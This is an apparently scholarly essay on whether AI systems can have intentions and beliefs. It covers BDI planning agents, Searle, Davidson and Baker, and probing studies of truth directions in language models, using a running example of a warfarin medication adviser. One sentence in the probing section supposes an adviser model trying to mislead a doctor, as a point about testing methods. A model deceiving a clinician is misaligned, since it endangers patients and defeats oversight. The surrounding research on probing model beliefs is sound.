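Bratman, Israel and Pollack, in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), turned the planning theory into a design for the reasoning part of an artificial agent. Most AI planners of the time worked out a whole plan in advance and were designed on the assumption that nothing would change in the meantime. Decision theorists assumed a ready-made list of options and asked which was best. A real agent has to produce options as well as weigh them, and circumstances may change while it does. The paper's solution was to let the agent's existing plans limit how much further reasoning it does.

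The design has four stores of information: beliefs, desires, a plan library and the agent's intentions, organised into plans. The plan library contains recipes, or information about which actions achieve which results. A recipe becomes part of a plan only when the agent adopts it.

AI researchers call programs built along these lines belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs. According to Pollock, in *Planning Agents*, the first one implemented was PRS, which Georgeff and Lansky described in 1987. The design by Bratman, Israel and Pollack was later called IRMA. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, calls BDI programs a notable case of a philosophical theory significantly influencing a field of AI.

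Suppose a hospital uses a program of this kind to advise on a patient who takes warfarin and has an infection. The program has already adopted part of a plan for what to recommend: an antibiotic starting today, discharge this afternoon, and no change to the warfarin dose before Friday's clotting test. It has not yet chosen the antibiotic. One cycle could go as follows.

1. A laboratory result arrives, and the program adds to its belief store that four drugs work against the bacterium. They are co-trimoxazole, an injected drug, and two other tablets that barely affect warfarin.
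2. The means-end reasoner detects that the plan lacks an antibiotic. It searches the plan library and returns the four drugs as options.
3. The compatibility filter compares each option with the rest of the plan. It removes co-trimoxazole, which would require a lower dose of warfarin, and the injection, which would keep the patient in hospital.
4. The deliberation process weighs the two remaining tablets. The 1988 paper doesn't specify how, but a designer could use expected value. One tablet is taken once a day and the other four times, and the once-daily tablet scores higher because patients miss fewer doses.
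5. The program adds the once-daily tablet to its plan and displays the recommendation. The plan now lacks a length of treatment, which gives the means-end reasoner its task for the next cycle.

Suppose a second result shows that co-trimoxazole works much better than the tablet against this strain. The opportunity analyser, a component that responds to such changes, proposes co-trimoxazole again. The drug still conflicts with the plan, so the compatibility filter would normally remove it. But the design also includes a filter override, a set of conditions under which the program reopens part of its plan. If a large difference in effectiveness is one of those conditions, the program weighs co-trimoxazole against the tablet and the fixed warfarin dose, though it may still keep its original plan.

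Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders in such a case and bold when it doesn't. Their example is an imaginary robot that has come to replace the picture tube in a computer terminal. If the robot finds that someone has merely turned the contrast down, caution helps, because turning it up is far cheaper than fitting a new tube. If it finds a spare tube slightly better than the one it brought, comparing the two may take more time than the improvement is worth. No override can get every case right, because an agent designed to avoid more pointless deliberation will also miss more changes worth making.

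As Cariani notes, the override also has to take much less effort than deliberation, or there would be no point in having it. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider whenever an incompatible option is valuable enough in some single respect, provided the agent can check that respect with almost no effort. For the medication program, effectiveness against the strain could be one such respect. The program would also have to check for the risk of bleeding, which is too serious for it to be bold about.

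### Whether the stored record is an intention

Whether a program has intentions depends on how it uses its stored records, not on whether a programmer has labeled a file "intentions." The medication program rules out a drug because of the recorded warfarin dose, and it starts a search because the antibiotic is missing. A diary can contain the entry "clotting test, Friday," but it has no process that searches for a way to get the patient to the laboratory.

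Bratman explains intentions by their roles and norms, so anything that plays all those roles and is subject to all those norms has a good claim to be an intention. Some philosophers object that intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani thinks this hardly matters for AI design, because a designer has reason to treat intentions separately from beliefs and desires whatever they are made of. Others object that a system of this kind is merely running a program. Pollock considers a version of this objection on which only agents that learn are real agents, and replies that a system that learns is also running a program, one for learning. So if the objection worked, it would count against the trained dosing model, version B, as well as against a program with written rules.

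A more serious difficulty is that the roles Bratman describes are relations to other mental states. An intention must fit the agent's beliefs and serve her desires. If the entries in the program's belief store are not beliefs, perhaps because they mean something only to the hospital's staff, then the record occupies the place of an intention in a system that has no mental states, and a realist about mental states would not count it as an intention. An interpretivist requires less, and can point out that treating the record as an intention helps predict what the program will do, for instance that it won't recommend co-trimoxazole unless an override condition applies.

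It is also unclear whether the norms apply to the program. The 1988 paper allows for "leaky" filters, which let some incompatible options through. If a leak led to an inconsistent plan, we would probably call the filter faulty, whereas we call a person with inconsistent intentions irrational. The difference would be smaller if the program could itself detect the conflict and give up one of the commitments.

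Russell (2021), in *The Myth of a State of Intending*, denies that intention is a mental state, even in people. On this view, an intention is an action whose sub-actions coordinate the rest of what the agent does. If this is right, no record that a program stores could be an intention, although the program's activity as a whole might be.

The record seems to play the part of an intention, and to be one if the records it works with are beliefs and desires. Two of the three medication advisers, version A (the list of drug pairs) and version B (the dosing model), have no such record, because they respond to one order at a time and store nothing that affects the next response. Version C, the language-model assistant, can write out a plan that the program around it stores and uses later. Whether the language model also forms plans internally is a question for experiments.

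### Tenenbaum's challenge

Sergio Tenenbaum agrees with Bratman that a theory of action must explain how people act over long periods, but thinks it can do so without giving future-directed intentions any norms of their own. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum describes someone baking a cake who stops between steps to listen to the radio. Baking is a "gappy" action, which continues even while the baker is doing nothing towards it, and it limits what the baker can reasonably do in the gaps. If a friend rings to ask for help with moving house, the baker answers, "sorry, I can't; I am baking a cake". On this account, the filtering that Bratman attributes to a special mental state is just part of pursuing any end that takes time.

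In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum adds that judgements about what one should do often impose the same requirements. Suppose I judge that I should be in Paris in November and know that I can get there only if I buy a ticket in October. I already have to buy the ticket, and forming an intention to go adds no further requirement. Tenenbaum accepts that we have intentions for the future but denies that they create requirements beyond those that come from our judgements or from what we are already doing.

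Brunero (2023), in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, offers a reply that Bratman could use. Suppose I decide to swim in a race tomorrow and know that I must register online. Registration is about to close, but I don't intend to register. I am being irrational, yet I haven't done anything towards swimming in the race. Tenenbaum can say that forming the intention was the start of the action, and that a gap followed. Brunero answers that a gap needs something on either side of it, and if I never take any step towards the race, there is no extended action for the gap to belong to. He suggests that Tenenbaum's theory should accept future-directed intentions as a second starting point alongside intentional action.

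Bratman also has a reply based on limited resources. *Minimalism about Intention* argues mainly against requirements that are supposed to follow from the nature of rational agency. Bratman defends the stability of intentions, the requirement not to reconsider them too readily, on the ground that human time and attention are limited. The paper's argument therefore doesn't refute the strongest part of his case, though Tenenbaum argues against this defence elsewhere.

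If Tenenbaum is right, a machine adviser would not need a separate store of intentions to be an agent that acts over time. It would still have to pursue an end intentionally.

### Planning as simulation

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an anonymised abstract for a 2026 conference, uses cognitive science to challenge Bratman's description of how planning works. It attributes to him the claims that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it makes the agent switch from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The abstract argues against both claims from reinforcement learning, a theory of how agents learn from the outcomes of their choices. In the model-based version, an agent learns a model of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another, and plans by using the model to simulate series of actions and calculate their expected outcomes.

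An agent choosing an antibiotic by expected value might assign 10 to steady clotting and 4 to disturbed clotting after the doctor has taken the best available corrective step. If co-trimoxazole disturbs clotting half the time, its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If another drug that is equally good against the infection disturbs clotting one time in ten, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. If a better corrective step raises the 4 to 8, the values become 9 and 9.8. The steps available later affect how good each choice looks now, so the agent assesses ends and means together. Experiments with two-stage choices often find that people choose this way, with their first choices reflecting both the likely second stage and the rewards available there.

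Bratman can accept much of this. He never held that an intention ends all deliberation. His traveller's decision to fly settles one question but raises others, such as whether to take a taxi or a bus. If people simulate before they decide, he can describe the simulation as the deliberation that leads to an intention. The experiments do count against the idea that people always choose an end before they consider means, but an intention could keep all its roles without that order.

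He can also argue that, unless the agent simulates everything again at each step, something has to preserve the result of the simulation and guide later steps, which is what he takes intentions to do. A very fast machine might be able to simulate everything again each time, and would then need intentions less than we do. Pollack and Ringuette, who tested the 1988 design in a simple grid world, accepted that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is very easy. But speed would not remove the need for coordination. A patient can't follow an adviser that recommends one antibiotic on Monday and another on Tuesday because the calculated values have shifted slightly.

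### Whose plan a treatment plan is

Suppose version C drafts a treatment plan that includes a tablet every morning, no alcohol and a clotting test on Friday. The doctor approves it and the patient agrees to follow it. Bratman pointed out in a footnote that "plan" can mean either an abstract structure, which different people could use, or the state of having a plan. The draft is a plan only in the abstract sense, or a "recipe" in the terms of the 1988 design. It becomes someone's plan when that person adopts it.

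The patient has adopted the plan if it plays the roles of an intention for her, for example if she arranges a lift to the laboratory and turns down a trip that would clash with the test. Signing a form is not enough. The doctor may have a related plan of her own, to read the result on Friday and adjust the dose. Neither of them needs to have written the draft, just as a cook can adopt a recipe from a book as her plan for dinner.

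The doctor and patient may also intend the treatment together. According to Bratman, people share an intention when each intends that they act together by way of both their intentions, with plans that fit together. Each must also believe, correctly, that the other's intention depends on her own, each must expect them to succeed if both persist, and all of this must be common knowledge between them. A doctor and patient can meet these conditions. Version C does not meet them if it produces the draft and keeps nothing, because it then has no continuing state that could depend on whether the patient carries on. A BDI program that kept the plan, followed the test results and revised its later recommendations would come closer, provided that its stored records were intentions.

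A patient can also adopt a plan without adopting the priorities behind it. The draft may include the ban on alcohol because the system gave more weight to a small reduction in the risk of bleeding than to the patient's enjoyment of wine. If she follows the plan without knowing this, her intentions guide what she does each day, but no policy of hers about how to weigh risk against pleasure guided the choice of plan. She governs her treatment more fully if she learns how the system weighed the two and decides whether she would weigh them the same way.

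## Whether a machine's states can be about anything

The doctor's belief that her patient takes warfarin is about that patient and that drug. Philosophers call what a state represents its content. The word "warfarin" in the patient's chart also has content, but only because clinicians use that word for the drug. Such content is derived, because it depends on the people who make or use the thing that carries it. The doctor's belief has original content, which does not depend on anyone else's interpretation. Davidson's and Bratman's theories both explain action by the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions, so under either theory a machine whose states had only derived content could not act.

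Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, finds derived content in every designed object. A shovel's handle reflects the size of the human hand, and the slope of a wheelchair ramp reflects how people get about. Either can misrepresent its users, and the possibility of error is one mark of content. Version A, the fixed list of drug pairs, has derived content because its content comes from pharmacists. It is less clear whether the states that version B (the dosing model) formed in training, or those that version C (the language-model assistant) forms as it processes a chart, have content of their own.

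### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument that a machine's states are not about anything comes from John Searle's 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs". Searle imagines someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person inside looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes out other shapes, which read like a native speaker's answers. The person understands neither the questions nor the answers.

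1. A computer running a program manipulates symbols according to their form alone.
2. Someone could do the same without knowing what any of the symbols mean.
3. So running a program is not enough for having states with original content.
4. So whatever meaning a computer's output has comes from people.

Many critics reply that the man is only one component, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, work outdoors and still not understand a word. His critics can say that the man would then contain a second system that does understand. By this point the two sides are mostly reporting different intuitions.

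A better reply accepts the third step and rejects the fourth. In *Problems of Rationality*, a posthumous collection, Davidson (2004) agrees that nobody can tell from a program what its marks mean, because the program specifies only the order in which they follow one another. But he denies that a device running the program must therefore lack meaning. A full account of someone's nerve cells would not tell us what she was thinking about either. Davidson doesn't mention Searle here, but his point limits what the Chinese Room can establish. A program does not guarantee content, but a computer also has a history and connections to the world, and these might supply it.

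Searle considered adding cameras and moving parts, and replied that a camera would only send more symbols into the room. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks camera signals have built-in meaning. But the signals from the doctor's eyes have no built-in meaning either, so it is a weaker answer to someone who thinks all content, including ours, depends on a long history of causal contact with things.

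Powers reports that Searle also challenges the idea that a computer could produce meanings of its own. Even if it did, Searle argues, we would have no reason to expect to understand its output, and it would be a strange coincidence if its meanings matched ours. For version C, a match would not be a coincidence, because it learned from text that people wrote. If it means anything by "bleeding", that training explains why it means roughly what we do.

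### Content that developers supply

In 2020, Longin relied on the Chinese Room and on Powers's distinction between internal and external intentional states. Internal states, such as beliefs, belong to the agent. External states are expressions such as sentences, maps and warnings on a screen.

1. The representations in AI systems do not emerge from the systems, because developers put them there.
2. So these representations are external.
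3. So current AI systems have no internal intentional states.

The first step is true of version A, but it conflicts with Longin's own description of systems like version B, which use machine learning to develop "internal representations of the world". If version B has a representation of this patient's risk of bleeding, training produced it and nobody typed it in. Longin adds that computers need external input before they can produce meaningful representations, but the same is true of people, since a doctor who had never received outside information would have no beliefs about warfarin.

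It is also doubtful that the second step follows from the first, because where a state came from doesn't determine whose state it is. The doctor may have learned about the interaction from a lecturer, but the belief is now hers, and she uses it when she prescribes.

O'Brien (2019) gives a better reason to care about what designers supply. *Intentional agency* argues that an intentional agent needs some causal independence from the desires its designer or its biology gave it. O'Brien imagines a computer that, when it is in a certain informational state, has an 80 percent chance of suppressing a desire its designer gave it. The designer no longer determines what the computer does, but it is still unclear whether the computer controls its own behaviour or is merely a place where causes meet. This worry is about control, so a machine could fail O'Brien's test and still have states that are about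 the world.

Powers, whose distinction Longin borrows, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that computers could in principle have internal intentional states and act on them. We never observe another person's reasons directly. A brain scan might help explain why someone behaved oddly, but it would not show us their reasons, which we state in terms of beliefs, desires and plans. So we cannot demand that a computer's reasons be visible in its circuits. Powers can think of no evidence that would show that a computer's internal states are not meaningful to it.

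Powers's argument undermines Longin's conclusion but gives little reason to believe the opposite. One could make the same argument about version A or a pocket calculator. We also have more evidence about other people than their words, since each of us knows our own case at first hand and other people are built much as we are. Powers defends only a possibility, and to go further we need an account of what gives a state its content.

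### Davidson on language and a shared world

Davidson had such an account, and it is demanding. According to Ludwig's *Triangulation Triangulated* (2011), Davidson's "Rational Animals" (1982) claims that a creature has beliefs and desires if and only if it can speak a language and interpret other speakers. The argument that language is necessary has four steps.

1. To have one belief, a creature must have many others.
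2. It must also understand that a belief can be mistaken.
3. It can come to understand this only by communicating with another creature about things to which they both respond.
4. So only creatures that communicate in a language have beliefs.

To support the first premise, Davidson borrows Norman Malcolm's story about a dog that chases a cat. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up an oak. We naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? A person's other beliefs would settle this question, but it is hard to see what would settle it for the dog, and Davidson doubts that we have identified a belief at all.

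Davidson makes a similar point about a computer that tells us Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30. The computer doesn't know this unless it also knows what a flight is, where Turin is and that Tuesday is a day of the week. It would need much of the basic information that people have before we could credit it with any belief.

The other premises rest on what Davidson called triangulation. Suppose a learner points at a bird and asks what it is, and a teacher answers "a cormorant". A chain of causes runs from the bird through the light to the learner's eye and brain. If we consider only the learner, the reaction could be to any link in that chain. But the teacher is reacting too, and the two chains meet at the bird. If the learner later calls a duck a cormorant, the teacher can also correct the mistake, and the learner finds out that calling something a cormorant doesn't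 make it one.

In *The AI-Stance*, a 2023 paper on whether people and machines can act jointly, Strasser and Wilby call Davidson's view "intellectualist" and make two objections. First, evidence from psychology suggests that infants and some animals can take part in joint action without meeting his conditions. Second, if beliefs come only as a complete web, every child must at some point go from having no beliefs to having a great many at once, but development seems gradual.

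Davidson could partly accept the second objection. In 1990 he wrote that thoughtfulness is best seen as a matter of degree, "as it surely is with a developing child". This makes his position more plausible but harder to use against machines, because a system with part of the web might then have something partway to belief. The third premise is also questionable. Even if we need contact with dogs to think about dogs, it doesn't follow that all thinking requires such contact, and thoughts about numbers seem not to. Davidson required direct contact only in the most basic cases, so he could reply that nobody can think about numbers without first having those basic thoughts.

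### Davidson's artificial thinkers

Longin describes the tradition of Anscombe, Bratman and Davidson as denying agency to computational systems. However, in "The Material Mind" Davidson imagined an artificial man called Art, physically indistinguishable from a human being inside and out. Leaving aside where Art came from, Davidson saw no more reason to deny that Art acts voluntarily than to deny it of any of us. We would change our minds if we opened Art up and found a radio receiver through which another person directed his movements.

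Davidson was more explicit in "Representation and Interpretation" (1990), where he saw no reason in principle why an artificial object could not think, intend and act. In his view, it didn't matter how the object came into existence or what it was made of. Davidson wrote that he would not change his mind about the philosopher Daniel Dennett's mental powers if Dennett turned out to be made of silicon chips.

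The object's history does matter. Suppose lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy seems to recognise his friends and answer questions in English. Davidson held that it would have no thoughts, because it has never had any contact with the people and things it seems to be thinking about. By this standard, Art would also have no thoughts on the day he was finished, and would have to acquire them by learning. Davidson's conclusion about the copy is hard to accept, since nobody who met it could tell it from him. But the conclusion follows if content comes from causal history, and anyone who rejects it has to say where else content could come from.

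In "Turing's Test", also from 1990, Davidson applied this requirement to a machine that converses through a terminal. Alan Turing had proposed asking whether an interrogator who exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer can tell which is which. Davidson accepted that sensible answers in English show that thought is responsible for them somewhere, but the thought might be the programmer's. If the programmer connected the words to things but gave the machine only rules for connecting words to other words, the output has meaning, but the machine means nothing by it.

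Davidson's remedy was to bring the machine into the open, where the interrogator could watch how its words depend on objects and events they can both observe. He concluded that a computer could think only if it had an appropriate history and physically resembled a person in important ways. The resemblance matters because the machine must respond to features of the world that people also notice, and must be able to reveal what it thinks. He admitted it was unclear how close the resemblance must be.

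### A system that uses language fluently

Davidson's language requirement excluded dogs because they don't talk. Version C produces language and can meet much of what the first premise demands. It can produce statements that warfarin is a drug, that it thins the blood, that thin blood clots slowly, and that slow clotting makes a fall more dangerous. The airline computer failed because it had one fact and none of the surrounding ones, a problem version C doesn't have.

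Meaning something by a word requires more than fluency, though. Davidson describes someone who learned the word "dog" from "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't. This person says "That's a dog" just when we would, but his word applies to cogs, so he is mistaken each time he uses it of a dog. What he means depends on how he learned the word as well as on how he uses it now.

Version C learned its words mainly from text, so its word "bruise" is connected to bruises through the many writers who had seen them. In the case Davidson had in mind, a programmer made the connection. Davidson required only that a thought "somehow" trace back causally to samples of what it is about, which allows for indirect connections. The doctor, for example, may know a rare clotting disorder only from a textbook. But she learned many of her other words by seeing and handling things while other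 people corrected her, and Davidson thought that nobody understands a language without numerous connections of this kind. A model trained on text alone would have none of them.

In use, version C has more than that. Suppose it misreads the patient's latest clotting result, the doctor points out the correct figure, and version C withdraws its advice and offers something different. Both are responding to the same result, and one has corrected the other, much as in the lesson about the cormorant. This case differs from the lesson in two ways. The result reaches version C only as a written report, whereas the doctor can also examine the patient. And we can't tell from the new advice alone whether version C has registered that its earlier statement was false or has merely produced text that suits the latest message. Experiments with language models have some bearing on that question.

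Davidson's conditions therefore don't support the same verdict on version C as on the dog. Version C meets the condition that the dog most obviously failed. If it falls short, it does so because it has too little contact with things, and the dog has plenty of that contact. Davidson left open how much contact is enough, even for people.

### Baker on the first-person perspective

Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that computers can't act because they can't think of themselves as "I". In *Machine Intentions* (2018), Berkich reconstructs Baker's argument and strengthens its third premise because her conclusion was about all possible machines.

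1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming an intention requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines necessarily lack such a perspective.
4. So machines cannot be agents.

The second premise depends on Hector-Neri Castañeda's account of intention, in which intending to do something is thinking "I shall do it" and endorsing that thought. No description can replace "I" in the thought. Oedipus, for example, can demand that the killer of Laius be found without realising that he is the killer. To support the third premise, Baker argued that machines only transform information according to rules, and that no amount of third-person information compels anyone to conclude anything about "me".

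Berkich attacks both premises. He argues against the second with the example of Thog, a caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger. If Thog had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing, the delay would probably kill him. Davidson's account requires only a pro attitude and a belief that doing one thing will bring about another. Thog's belief has to be about Thog, but he needn't think of himself as "I" to have it. Likewise, a robot could represent itself as avoiding a rock by turning left without representing itself as "I". Baker later moved in this direction by distinguishing the robust first-person perspective of people from a rudimentary one, which a dog has when it digs up a bone it buried.

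Berkich objects to the third premise on the grounds that Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. It fits a wind-up toy car whose route depends on which notched disk its owner puts in, but machines can also gather information that no programmer had. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, for example, built maps of their surroundings and chose their own routes to destinations that mission control had set. This is true, but it doesn't answer Baker, because information that a machine gathers for itself may still be third-person. Berkich also grants that nobody knows how to program the first-person perspective she had in mind.

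The outcome therefore depends on the reply to the second premise. Berkich relies on Davidson's account of intention. Davidson thought that nothing can replace "I" as a way of placing oneself in the world, but he didn't make thinking of oneself as "I" a condition of acting for a reason. The condition also seems too strict for people, since a doctor absorbed in her work can cancel an order on purpose without thinking about herself.

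When version C writes "I recommend a different antibiotic", the word "I" is poor evidence that it has a perspective, because the text it learned from is full of such sentences. If Berkich is right, version C needs something more modest, a state that represents its own output and what that output will lead to. Berkich concedes that it takes a further argument to show that a machine can have attitudes such as beliefs at all.

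### Biology and consciousness

Besides his argument about programs, Searle held that content comes from biology. Strasser and Wilby quote a passage in which he lists consciousness and intentionality as parts of our biological life, alongside growth, digestion and the secretion of bile. On this view, a computer lacks content because it lacks the biological processes that produce it.

Strasser and Wilby reply that the way living things meet the conditions for agency may be only one way of meeting them. Searle's comparison with digestion needs support, because we know what digestion does to food and can see that no program does it, but he did not identify the biological process that makes a state be about warfarin. Having rejected both Searle's view and Davidson's, Strasser and Wilby assume by default that some artificial systems can take part in joint action, as minimal agents whose abilities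 fall well short of a person's. The failure of two arguments against machines is not evidence for this assumption. The positive support comes from research on infants, who seem to act with others using simple representations that don't belong to a rich web of beliefs.

Searle also held that a state has content of its own only if it is conscious or could become conscious. Powers denies this and points out that a book has contents without being conscious. This is a poor example, because a book's content is derived. A sleeping doctor is a better one, since she still believes that warfarin thins the blood. Searle can answer that she could wake up and think about it. Anyone who accepts that answer will want to know whether machines can be conscious before crediting them with beliefs. Davidson's conditions of language, history and interpretability don't include consciousness, and most of the other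 arguments considered here don't depend on it either. Baker's is the exception, because the perspective she required involves self-consciousness.

### Interpretivism and realism about the three advisers

Many of these disputes stem from a disagreement about what it means to have a belief. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, which he called stances. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as we do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett's example was a chess-playing computer, whose moves we predict best by assuming that it wants to win and can see the threats on the board. Interpretivists hold that a system has beliefs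 if we can reliably predict its behavior from the intentional stance, and that there is no further fact to discover about whether it has them.

Realists think that whether a machine has mental states depends on more than how it behaves or whether it is useful to attribute such states to it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply. It could converse as well as a person, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. Powers, also a realist, rejects the idea that we should attribute reasons to computers merely because it is useful, and requires the machine to have states that really are its reasons.

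Davidson combined interpretivism with a requirement about history. He thought that the only way to tell whether a device has beliefs is to interpret its behaviour as we would a person's, and that knowing its program is not enough. This is because we identify beliefs partly by their rational connections. Someone who believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu should also believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti, and if too many such connections are missing, what we have found are not beliefs. But he also required a device to have the right history, and two devices could behave identically even if only one had that history.

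The two views hardly differ on version A, because its written rule already predicts everything that attributing beliefs to it would. They begin to differ on version B. A pharmacist who has never seen the model's internal numbers can predict that it will recommend less warfarin for an older patient by asking what dose would be sensible. This is a modest success for the intentional stance, and an interpretivist can credit version B with a few beliefs about the patient. Strasser and Wilby would add that such predictions succeed only within the model's task, and they propose a separate "AI-stance" for systems that are rational only within a limited domain. A realist will not count the pharmacist's success as enough, because the model may contain a state that stands for the risk of bleeding and shapes the dose, or only a formula linking ages and test results to doses.

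The gap is widest for version C. Nobody can work out from its billions of internal numbers what it will write about a patient. But someone who supposes that it believes the patient takes warfarin and aims to avoid a bleed can often predict which drugs it will warn against. For an interpretivist, that is enough to attribute the belief and the aim to version C, provided the predictions hold up when the doctor rephrases the question or approaches it differently. If version C warned against co-trimoxazole in one wording and recommended it in the next, the interpretivist would have to withdraw the attribution. A realist might keep it, since people with real beliefs also contradict themselves, but would want to know whether a single internal state about the warfarin helped produce both answers.

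## Whether current AI systems have beliefs

Even if researchers found a single internal state behind several of version C's answers about warfarin, that state could be a supposition, a goal or a trace of the words in the question rather than a belief. A belief differs from these in what it depends on, how long it lasts and what it leads to. The doctor's belief that her patient takes warfarin depends on whether the patient really takes it, and it persists unless she learns something new. Together with her belief that co-trimoxazole strengthens warfarin, it leads her to conclude that the antibiotic is risky for this patient, which affects what she prescribes.

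### Criteria for machine belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for an internal state of a language model to count as belief-like.

- Accuracy: what researchers decode from the state should be reasonably accurate on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs should be consistent, so that a sentence and its paraphrase get the same verdict and a sentence and its negation get opposite ones. The same decoding should also work for logical combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
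- Uniformity: the model should represent truth in the same way across different subjects, so that one method of decoding works for all of them.
- Use: the model should tend to use the state, in a role appropriate for belief, in determining what it outputs.

All four conditions come in degrees. Accuracy is required only on fairly plain questions, and the requirement resembles Davidson's view that we can't interpret a speaker without assuming that most of her beliefs are true. The practical purpose of uniformity is to let researchers read off a model's beliefs on subjects where nobody knows the right answer. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense. Similarly, we don't require the doctor's brain to store her beliefs about drugs and about cities in the same format. A failure of uniformity therefore counts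 less against belief than a failure of use.

They leave open whether belief also requires stability over time. The standard Bayesian rule says that someone who learns E should change her probability for H to the one she previously gave H on the supposition of E, or P₁(H) = P₀(H | E). Suppose version C puts the risk of a serious bleed at 10 percent, and at 40 percent if the clotting test is abnormal. When an abnormal result arrives, the estimate should rise to 40 percent and stay there when the doctor then asks about diet.

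Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, approaches the question through theories of what gives a mental state its content. Most of these theories rely on an information condition, a use condition, or both. Under the information condition, a state represents something if it carries information about it, meaning that the two correlate in the relevant circumstances. Under the use condition, a state represents something, roughly, if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at that thing. The information condition works well for perception but less well for abstract matters like democracy, and the use condition alone often leaves it unclear which of several things a state represents. Philosophers therefore increasingly combine the two.

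Chalmers's main addition to the four criteria is a distinction between what a state represents and the attitude the system takes to it. A state in version C that represents "this patient bleeds" could be part of a prediction, a supposition or a goal, and each would affect the advice very differently. Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of all an AI system's important beliefs, goals and other attitudes. An entry for a chess program might record that it judges, with a probability of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win.

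Chalmers also allows for "generalised" attitudes that do not require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70, and all three medication advisers would qualify just as easily. Attributing such attitudes helps predict what a system will do, but Davidson's theory requires beliefs of the sort the doctor has. Version B, the dosing model, does poorly by that standard. An internal estimate of bleeding risk could be accurate and determine the dose, but version B takes in only a fixed set of measurements, so nobody could test whether the estimate is consistent across statements containing "not" and "or". It also covers only one subject, so nobody could test for uniformity across subjects.

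### How researchers look for a belief

Most of the evidence on whether language models have beliefs comes from probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations. Activations are the numbers each layer of the model computes as it processes a text.

1. Researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France".
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the final full stop, where the model can draw on the whole sentence.
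3. They train the probe to sort true statements from false ones using only these numbers, without the sentences.
4. They test it on new statements, new topics and negated sentences.
5. They change the activations and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

A linear probe computes p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where h is the list of activations for one statement, μ is the average over the training statements, w is the list of weights the probe learns, and σ converts the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers call w the truth direction. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but this example uses two. If h − μ is (1.5, −0.5) and w is (2, 1), the sum is 2.5 and p is about 0.92, so the probe classes the statement as true. A researcher might then subtract w from the activations, which leaves (−0.5, −1.5), a sum of −2.5 and a p of about 0.08. If the model had been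 using this direction to represent truth, it should now treat the statement as false.

Probes that seem to reveal whether a model takes a statement to be true may be picking up something else. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained such probes, but their statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even after the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

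Step 5 is needed because a model may contain information that it never uses. The best-known successful test used a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. When they changed the activations encoding a black tile to encode a white one, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. Testing whether a model uses beliefs is harder, because the right effect depends on the model's other states, such as its goals. If version C were trying to inform the doctor, changing a true belief to a false one should make its advice worse, but if it were trying to mislead her, the same change might make it tell her the truth.

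### Probe results from 2025 and 2026

Probes had failed on negated sentences, but it was unclear whether the probes or the models caused the failure. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of those statements, using Llama models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Truth directions carried over well to simple logical variations, but less well to general question-answering tests.

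*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) shows that a probe's performance depends heavily on the layer it is trained on. The study covered four models with 2 billion to 9 billion parameters, mainly the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every pair is ranked the wrong way round. A probe trained on simple statements about cities was nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards, but from layer 4 to layer 10 it scored close to 0 on the negated versions.

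The early layers seem to register whether the city and the country belong together. Paris and Australia do not, so the probe gives a low score to the true sentence "The city of Paris is not in Australia". At layer 7, a direction that flips with the word "not" explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variation in the activations, while a general direction that tracks truth with or without negation explained about 10 percent. The two explained similar shares at layer 12, and the general direction explained more in later layers. A probe that fails on negation may therefore have been applied to too early a layer.

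A separate problem was that a probe trained on easier statements did poorly on harder ones. One task used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on these, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The activations therefore did contain information about truth, but the direction learned from the easier task did not capture it. By the four criteria, this is a failure of uniformity, not of accuracy. A probe that reliably shows whether version C represents "co-trimoxazole interacts with warfarin" as true might fail on "exactly two of this patient's six medicines interact".

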